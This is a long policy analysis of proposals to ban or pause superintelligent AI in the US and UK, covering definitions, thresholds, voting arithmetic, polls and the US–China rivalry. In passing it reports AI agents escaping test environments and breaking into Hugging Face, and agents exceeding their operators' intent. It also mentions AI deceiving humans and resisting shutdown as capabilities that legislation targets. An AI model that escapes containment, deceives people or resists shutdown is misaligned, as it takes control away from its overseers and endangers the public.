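The sponsors changed their definition of the AI to be banned between announcing the bill and introducing it. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, they wanted to ban AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

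The second definition requires a model to exceed humans, not just match them, and replaces "a broad range" with "most domains". A model that was as good as people at writing, programming, translation and exam questions, but worse in most other domains, would meet the first definition but be legal under the second.

The first definition might have covered a product already on the market. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, and AGI means AI that equals humans across most tasks, Astra would have counted as superintelligence under the first summary. The new agency would also have had to "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence under that summary. The change in definition makes it easier for the sponsors to argue that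 they want to ban a future technology, not a current one.

The new wording is still stricter than the October 2025 statement, which covers only systems far better than all humans at essentially everything. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify whether AI must exceed the average person or the best experts. If the threshold is the average person, the ban could take effect years earlier than if it is the best experts.

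The ban also covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how it compares with humans at other tasks. A system that excelled only at designing viruses might therefore be illegal. This capability would be hard to prove because nobody can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, so a regulator would have to rely on warning signs.

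### The ban on precursors

The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

This provision could matter more in the short term than the ban on superintelligence, because some existing systems may already have the forbidden abilities. In its 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette listed deceiving humans among the things AI could already do. The bill might outlaw many current models if any strategic lie told in a laboratory test counts as deception, but none if the deception must be sustained and successful. Casar presumably has the narrower meaning in mind, since he told reporters that the bill would not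 pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considers the restriction on self-modification critical because it targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The reasoning is that a legal AI system able to improve itself might become an illegal one before any inspector noticed, so a law that banned only the final product would come too late.

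Deciding when AI is developing AI is difficult. An engineer who asks a model to fix one line of code is clearly still in charge, and a company whose models design, train and test their successors unaided is clearly doing what Casar wants to stop. Most research that uses AI falls in between. The new department would need a rule for these cases, and companies would have a strong incentive to keep a person nominally in charge.

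### How the pause would work

Unlike the permanent ban, the pause would be temporary. The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

The threshold is low by current standards. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the limit. The 2023 pause letter would have allowed companies to keep training models as powerful as GPT-4, whereas the bill would stop them. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, which is well below the limit, even though DeepSeek released that model almost two years after GPT-4.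 As developers learn to train powerful models with fewer operations, such models could fall below a fixed threshold. A secretary could lower the threshold, but only after taking office.

The pause is also stricter than the "ban" in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than existing systems. Sanders and Casar would also stop them from changing existing systems. This could prevent some safety fixes, because developers use fine-tuning, a form of extra training, partly to make models refuse dangerous requests. If someone discovered during the pause that a released model gave good advice on making nerve gas, its developer might be unable to retrain it without an exemption, but could still block such requests with a separate filter or withdraw the model.

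The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules, so its length would depend on the government. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department, but one who wanted AI to advance quickly seems unlikely to do so. Such a president would be more tempted to staff the department fast with people sympathetic to the industry and have them write weak rules. The bill relies on scientific advisers to prevent this, but officials could ignore them.

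### The department and the penalties

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level agency that monitors the most capable systems throughout their existence and supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with mandatory licensing for advanced AI that falls short of it.

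Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the summer's best-known incident, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment. To prevent a similar incident, the department would have to catch the danger in the company's plans or while monitoring its tests. Its ability to do so would depend largely on whether it could hire people who understood the systems as well as the companies' staff did.

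People who recklessly violate certain provisions of the Act could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to The Standard. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A researcher who was surprised by what a model could do would therefore have a defence, but one who had dismissed a colleague's warnings might not.

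The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, they propose a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. By contrast, the minimum fine in S. 2938, the Senate bill on testing advanced AI, would come to $365 million for a year of continuous violations. A company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in the world might regard that as a cost of doing business, though the fine could be higher.

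Sanders argues that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. His office quotes past commitments by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and a similar one by Anthropic. These quotations support the pause better than the ban, because the companies promised to stop until they had adequate safeguards, and none of them promised to give up superintelligence forever.

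### Who supports the bill

The sponsors named in press coverage are all on the left: Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and two House Democrats, Casar and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Neither Roll Call nor The Standard names a Republican cosponsor. By contrast, most Republican voters in the Data for Progress poll supported the bill, and Bannon had also called for curbs on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly eight days earlier.

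Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and objected to the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current course. But he described a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like support for a conditional ban than for the permanent one in the bill.

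The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares many of the sponsors' fears, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the race. The group's decision matters because the bill has few supporters in the majority party and needs allies who can talk to that party's members.

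Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the AI and State departments to pursue such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

### What other lawmakers want

Most of the alternatives in Congress are mandatory standards. The table sorts the main proposals by what they would do to AI development.

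| Proposal | Main backers | Ban | Pause | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar and Ansari (Democrats) | Permanent | Until rules are in place | Approval before release |
| S. 4214, data-centre moratorium | Sanders | No | On construction only | Left to later legislation |
| S. 2938, federal testing | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | No, but requires options for one | No | Compulsory evaluation |
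| Great American AI Act, a draft | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | No | No | Rules for leading developers |
| Agreement with China | Khanna (Democrat) | No | No | Inspections and safety standards |
| June 2026 executive order | Trump (Republican) | No | No | Voluntary only |

Among Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri has come closest to the sponsors' position. He introduced S. 2938 in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* also lists a cosponsor from Tennessee, whose senators are both Republicans. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, so the bill would affect fewer models than theirs.

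Hawley's bill would not ban superintelligence, but it would require the testing programme to propose ways of "preventing or managing" it if it seemed likely to arise. The text published by the U.S. Senate mentions nationalisation as one option. The energy secretary would have 360 days after the bill became law to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The bill could appeal to supporters of an eventual ban as a way to collect evidence for one, and to opponents because Congress would have to vote again before anything stronger took effect.

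The Senate had not debated S. 2938 on the floor by mid-2026, even though the bill has sponsors from both parties and contains no ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more drastic and has no known Republican support, so it will probably struggle to get even a vote.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June, a text lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would set rules for companies that build the most capable models and define a role for independent organisations that verify their safety. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among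 the terms to be defined.

Obernolte's approach, unlike Sanders's, assumes that developers can reduce the risk of catastrophe to a level society should accept, and that the law should specify that level and require checks that companies reach it. A permanent ban makes sense only if no such level exists for superintelligence, or if nobody can be trusted to judge when a company has reached it.

Ro Khanna of California is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. When Sanders introduced his bill, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This is a smaller demand than a joint ban, but enforcing either would require each country to let outsiders inspect its AI projects. An inspection agreement could therefore be a step towards a ban or a substitute for one.

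Other politicians supported oversight in more general terms. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That same month, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The Associated Press considers both Democrats potential presidential candidates.

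These positions resemble those of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, most of whom preferred standards to a halt. Lawmakers who back standards can plausibly claim to represent most voters if the standards they pass do what those voters expect.

### After the Democrats won Congress

Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won the House and Senate, which they did on 3 November. In a post on X the next day, Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The Standard quotes her as wanting all three at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1".

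Ansari was urging her party to support a ban, not announcing a party position. She entered the House in 2025 and does not lead a committee or subcommittee. Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Standard reports that a Democratic leader in either chamber joined her call. One user who replied to her post, claiming to have terminal lung cancer, asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life.

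Democrats won the election, but Republicans run both chambers until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law expire at the end of a Congress, so S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will have to be reintroduced with new numbers. In November, S. 5493 was still with the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10538 with the House Oversight Committee, which had received them in September.

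Committee chairs will decide whether a new version gets a hearing. The senior member of the majority party usually becomes chair, which makes it possible to guess who will matter:

- **Maria Cantwell** of Washington has been the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce in recent years. In 2024 she introduced a bill with members of both parties to develop voluntary AI standards, which is a long way from a ban.
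- **Khanna** would be the natural choice to lead the House's China committee, if Democrats keep it. He could promote his inspection agreement there.
- **Sanders** chaired the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions from 2023 to 2025 and could do so again. He would not control his own bill, but he could hold hearings on what AI does to workers and call company executives to testify.

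Ansari sits on a House Oversight subcommittee that deals with cybersecurity and information technology, so she could question witnesses about the bill if the committee took it up. Hearings are probably the most that supporters can count on in early 2027. They can also press for a vote in the full House, where a majority party can pass a bill alone. With a narrow majority, Democrats would need nearly all their members to support a ban, including those who prefer standards.

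### The votes a ban would need

In the Senate, opponents can keep a debate going indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump rejects such limits, so supporters have to plan for a veto.

Democrats need at least 51 senators for control, because the Republican vice president, JD Vance, breaks ties. They went into the election with 47, counting Sanders and another independent, so reaching 60 would have taken a net gain of 13 seats. The table shows how many Republican votes the bill would need if Democrats had the narrowest possible majority in each chamber and if they had a more comfortable one, assuming every Democrat votes for it.

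| Democratic seats | Republicans needed to end debate | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: 51 | 9 of 49 | 16 of 49 |
| Senate: 55 | 5 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| House: 218 | No such vote | 72 of 217 |
| House: 240 | No such vote | 50 of 195 |

Overriding a veto would take between a quarter and a third of the Republicans in each chamber, depending on the size of the Democratic majority, plus one more for every Democrat who votes no. S. 2938, which would only require testing of AI systems, has at most a few Republican backers in the Senate. The Sanders–Casar bill has no known Republican backers.

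A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto already has the 60 needed to end debate, so the 60-vote rule matters only for bills that the president is willing to sign. A united Democratic majority could change that rule with 51 votes, as Senate majorities of both parties have done for nominations, but Trump could still veto whatever it passed. He could also veto budget bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate. Those bills may not contain provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly break that restriction.

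Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted against him because the bill paid for things they wanted, such as higher salaries for soldiers. Supporters of AI safety could try to attach a provision to a similar bill. This tactic suits a modest measure, such as compulsory testing, better than a ban, which could lead members to abandon the whole bill.

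A treaty would face the same problem, since it needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Sanders often cites Ronald Reagan's willingness to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Senate approved their 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles by 93 to 5. The vote shows that such majorities are possible, but they depend heavily on the president, who in this case had negotiated the treaty himself and asked his own party to support it. If Trump agreed with Xi to limit superintelligence, many Republicans who would never vote for Sanders's bill might support the agreement.

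Otherwise, the earliest realistic opportunity for a ban will probably come after Trump leaves office in January 2029. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress already see the bill as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates, and Sanders wants candidates to "start talking about it now". With a president who supported a ban, Democrats would not need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto, but they would still need 60 votes in the Senate or the will to change its rules.

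## Lawmakers and public opinion outside the United States

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence, two weeks before Sanders introduced his in the US Senate. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. By then the group had spent almost two years briefing British politicians on the dangers of superintelligence.

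### How ControlAI recruited lawmakers

ControlAI initially asked politicians to support binding regulation rather than a ban. Politicians who sign its *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the UK to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A signature therefore doesn't show that a lawmaker wants to forbid superintelligence.

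lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a co-written forum post, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. ControlAI lists its supporters without their parties, but they include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, Scottish National Party (SNP), Plaid Cymru and Green politicians, as well as a former Conservative minister for AI.

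About three full-time staff did most of this work, starting in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. They wrote to politicians they didn't know to ask for a meeting, where they explained the risk and asked for a signature. They held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed afterwards. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest comparison, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, half ControlAI's rate. But Zero Hour asked them to back a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment than endorsing regulation in general. The post's writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

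Public pressure evidently played little part in persuading MPs to sign ControlAI's statement. The group's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. In June 2026 a petition to Parliament by Simon Guy Woolley for a global ban on superintelligence had 63 signatures, but most petitions get little publicity, so the low count is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

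The campaign also had far less access to ministers than the AI industry did. lgonza found records of 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI.

### Ten peers on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the UK government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Five favoured a moratorium or prohibition: Hunt, two Liberal Democrats, the Bishop of Hereford and the unaffiliated Baroness Foster. The other five, who included Conservatives and another Labour peer, opposed one or doubted that it could work.

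Hunt's best precedent was the 14-day limit on human embryo research, which a British committee under Mary Warnock proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The example shows that a country can set a limit before a technology reaches it, and Hunt argued that the clear rules later helped British research. But unlike an embryo's age, an AI system's progress toward superintelligence has no agreed measure.

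Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years. The treaty did come into force in that time, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. A superintelligence treaty might not need every country at first, but it would need all those able to build superintelligence.

Most of the doubters did not object to a moratorium in principle. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term because Trump would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), thought it unenforceable. The Conservative Lord Markham feared a one-sided halt that North Korea or al-Qaeda would ignore, because he believed superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Only Lord Stevenson, the other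 Labour peer, argued that nobody should suppress the technology. An enforceable agreement among the main powers would answer several of these objections, but a British ban alone would not.

Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to control most AI at the point of use. She would not speculate about new laws. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating how people use a system is futile once it is beyond human control.

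### The Sobel bill

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill compares it with human performance. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, Sobel's bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can subvert or neutralise the "relevant human authorities". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a May 2026 draft with an almost identical definition of superintelligence, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

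The draft also restricts "precursors", so that enforcement doesn't have to wait until an AI can defeat the army. It names four abilities that a system might exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately making a material improvement in any of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Automating AI research would carry the same penalties.

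These provisions could affect ordinary businesses well before anyone builds superintelligence. A security firm that trained an autonomous AI to break into its clients' systems and find weaknesses might commit an offence, because the draft rules out both good intentions and compliance with voluntary safety codes as defences.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement. The number of signatories is fairly close to the 93 at Westminster who had signed that statement by May, so ControlAI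 doesn't seem to have lost most of its parliamentary support by asking for a ban.

The UK government refused to back the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

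Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which recommended milder measures in September. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*, the committee called for stricter duties for riskier AI systems, a single regulator and a prohibition on uses incompatible with human rights. Ministers who want to act without banning superintelligence could adopt these proposals.

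### How the government's position changed

In January 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was "achievable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence update*).

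Burnham went further on 30 November and warned a committee of MPs that the world was near a "tipping point". He cited a letter in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). That week Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, but argued that Britain should build AI itself so that British values would shape it (LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

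Despite their alarm, they did not support a ban. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit without misuse. He hopes leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

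The first guardrail, a requirement of human control, could forbid superintelligence or only make companies pass some tests. The standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey are just as open to interpretation. Burnham's release describes AI that improves itself without human direction as a tipping point but, unlike ControlAI's draft, does not propose to forbid research on it.

Backbenchers kept asking for further action. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured a debate on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake planned to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems and British leadership of international talks.

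### A pause in six countries

In September 2026, Politico and Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, the same choice they gave people in the United States. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language outlet. The pause option described AI as already advanced enough, while the option to continue included a promise of major benefits for humanity.

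Irtafax gives ranges rather than a result for each country, but they show that a pause led in all of them. Even if one country had both the lowest support for a pause and the highest support for continuing, a pause would still lead there by 5.3 points. With 2,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a lead of more than about 4 points, though weighting could raise that figure. No country had a clear majority for a pause, because the highest support, 50.8%, was only 0.8 points above half, well within the ±2.2-point margin of error.

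Among Americans, 48% supported the pause, roughly in the middle of the six countries, and 31% supported continuing, which was at or near the lowest share. Americans were also unusually pessimistic. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five.

Party affects people's views less outside the United States, at least on the speed of AI development. Politico observed that supporters of different parties shared similar worries, particularly in Europe and Canada, whereas Trump's voters were noticeably less keen on a pause than the American left. Drawing on a separate survey of nine countries, Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* concludes that left-wing hostility to AI is "Anglo-American rather than European". Britain may therefore be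 more divided by party over AI in general than over a pause.

General opinions of AI vary much more between countries than support for a pause does. In the survey that Social Europe discusses, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found the same pattern in another nine-country poll. Support for a pause may be similar across countries because many continental Europeans have not made up their minds about AI. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about its merits or didn't know. A pause may appeal to them because it delays a decision, in which case their support could disappear once they form an opinion.

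Social Europe also concludes that Europeans want rules rather than bans. This matches American voters' preference for standards in June, but Politico's survey can't test the conclusion because it didn't offer standards as an option.

In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, Public First found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media (2026)). But this concern may not affect how they vote.

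### Lawmakers in Canada and the European Union

ControlAI has taken its campaign to Canada and Germany, where it asks for more than it first did in Britain. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and names the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves as a supporter. (The German text says that "Canada" should negotiate the regime, so ControlAI presumably copied it from a Canadian version.)

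According to lgonza, one ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The hearings show that lawmakers were paying attention, but not how many would vote for a ban.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. Irtafax reports that she announced talks with leading AI laboratories and international work on testing, early warning and safety. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about the threshold at which the Sanders–Casar bill would halt development. European politicians can therefore respond to public concern by tightening an existing law, which members of Congress cannot do.

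### Why China matters for a cap

A national cap is easier to defend at home if other countries want one too. If allies have no cap, a company that could not build superintelligence in California might move the work to London or Paris. The position of rivals matters more, because opponents can argue that a cap would give a hostile power the advantage.

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues that an American ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

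Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show when two rival states would each choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state weighs the harm from losing control of AI against the benefit of winning safely. If both consider the harm great enough, both stop. If they consider it somewhat smaller, each would stop if it trusted the other to do the same. But if only the leading state is sufficiently worried, it may pause while the other keeps racing to overtake it. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The two-player model leaves out companies and smaller countries, but it does show why concern in Washington or London isn't enough, since the leadership in Beijing would also have to see the danger as greater than the benefit of winning.

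Survey evidence from China is a poor guide to whether the public there would oppose a ban. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the share of Chinese respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025 in Ipsos polls. But people can become happier with the AI they use and still not want companies to build something much more powerful. Optimism also rose by 10 points in France and 12 in Germany over the same period, and a pause was still the more popular option in both countries in September 2026.

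China's leaders would decide whether to support a ban without an election. In September the foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call for slower development by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). The magazine also quotes Xi as expecting AI to "always remain under human control". He could mean that China would refuse to build a system it could not control, or that a ban is unnecessary because AI will remain controllable.

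Burnham's summit could help clarify China's position, since China and the United States both belong to the G20. But if Xi signed a compact based on the four guardrails, he would commit China to safety principles, not to a limit on what its companies may build.

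## Opposition from the White House, security arguments and industry

Supporters of an American ban cannot promise that China would stop too. Opponents have built their main security argument on that uncertainty.

### The case against stopping first

Superintelligence might help its owner design weapons, break into an enemy's networks and do research faster than any rival. The first country to control it could then gain a military and economic lead that nobody else could close. American companies are ahead, but perhaps not by much. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Chinese developers could then continue towards superintelligence. An AI that escaped control in China would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped in the United States, so the United States would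 have lost its lead without making Americans much safer.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

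The argument is strong against one country stopping alone but much weaker against a ban that China joins. It also depends on the winner being able to control a superintelligence, because building one first is worth nothing if nobody can control it. The Sanders–Casar bill is more vulnerable to the argument than a treaty would be, because its domestic pause would begin whether or not China agreed to anything.

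### Trump's position

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China had signed their appeal, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Trump compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who predicted disaster from global warming.

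He also gave two reasons for pressing ahead, competition and growth. In the passages reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins" and claimed that the United States was well ahead of China. He also expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He promised to be careful by having the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies watch the industry. Prosecutors can punish a company after its AI has done damage, which may deter carelessness, but they could do little about a system that had already escaped human control.

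Trump announced in the speech that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its documents. He means the term to cover all AI, including chatbots already on sale. If the new name catches on, some poll respondents may take a question about banning superintelligence to be about banning AI altogether.

Chinese agreement might not be enough to change Trump's mind. Before he met Xi Jinping, Trump expected AI to be a big topic but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. If Trump opposed limits only because China might ignore them, he would have had a reason to ask Xi for limits on both countries.

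Trump's position had barely changed by November. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good", conceded that it had "some bad elements", and again opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has emphasised the risks more. In a speech on 10 November, he called for the United States and China to cooperate against shared dangers while competing for supremacy, and to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He did not propose a limit on what either country may build.

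### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After the September summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government published nearly the same text but kept the ordinary name for the technology, calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

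Neither government explained how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. These questions matter because an American company whose agents had broken out of a test might not want Beijing to know. In mid-November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had still not indicated whether the channel was operating.

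Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side put this in a written statement. The agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it while building superintelligence.

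Some people have likened the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is encouraging for supporters of a treaty because the two governments later agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. But they did so in 1972, nine years after setting up the hotline, and AI companies may build superintelligence in less time than that.

### Could a treaty answer the objection?

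A treaty would answer the security argument if each country could check that the other was obeying it. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because training the most powerful models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Under their proposal, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from insiders. Governments would track every new chip from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

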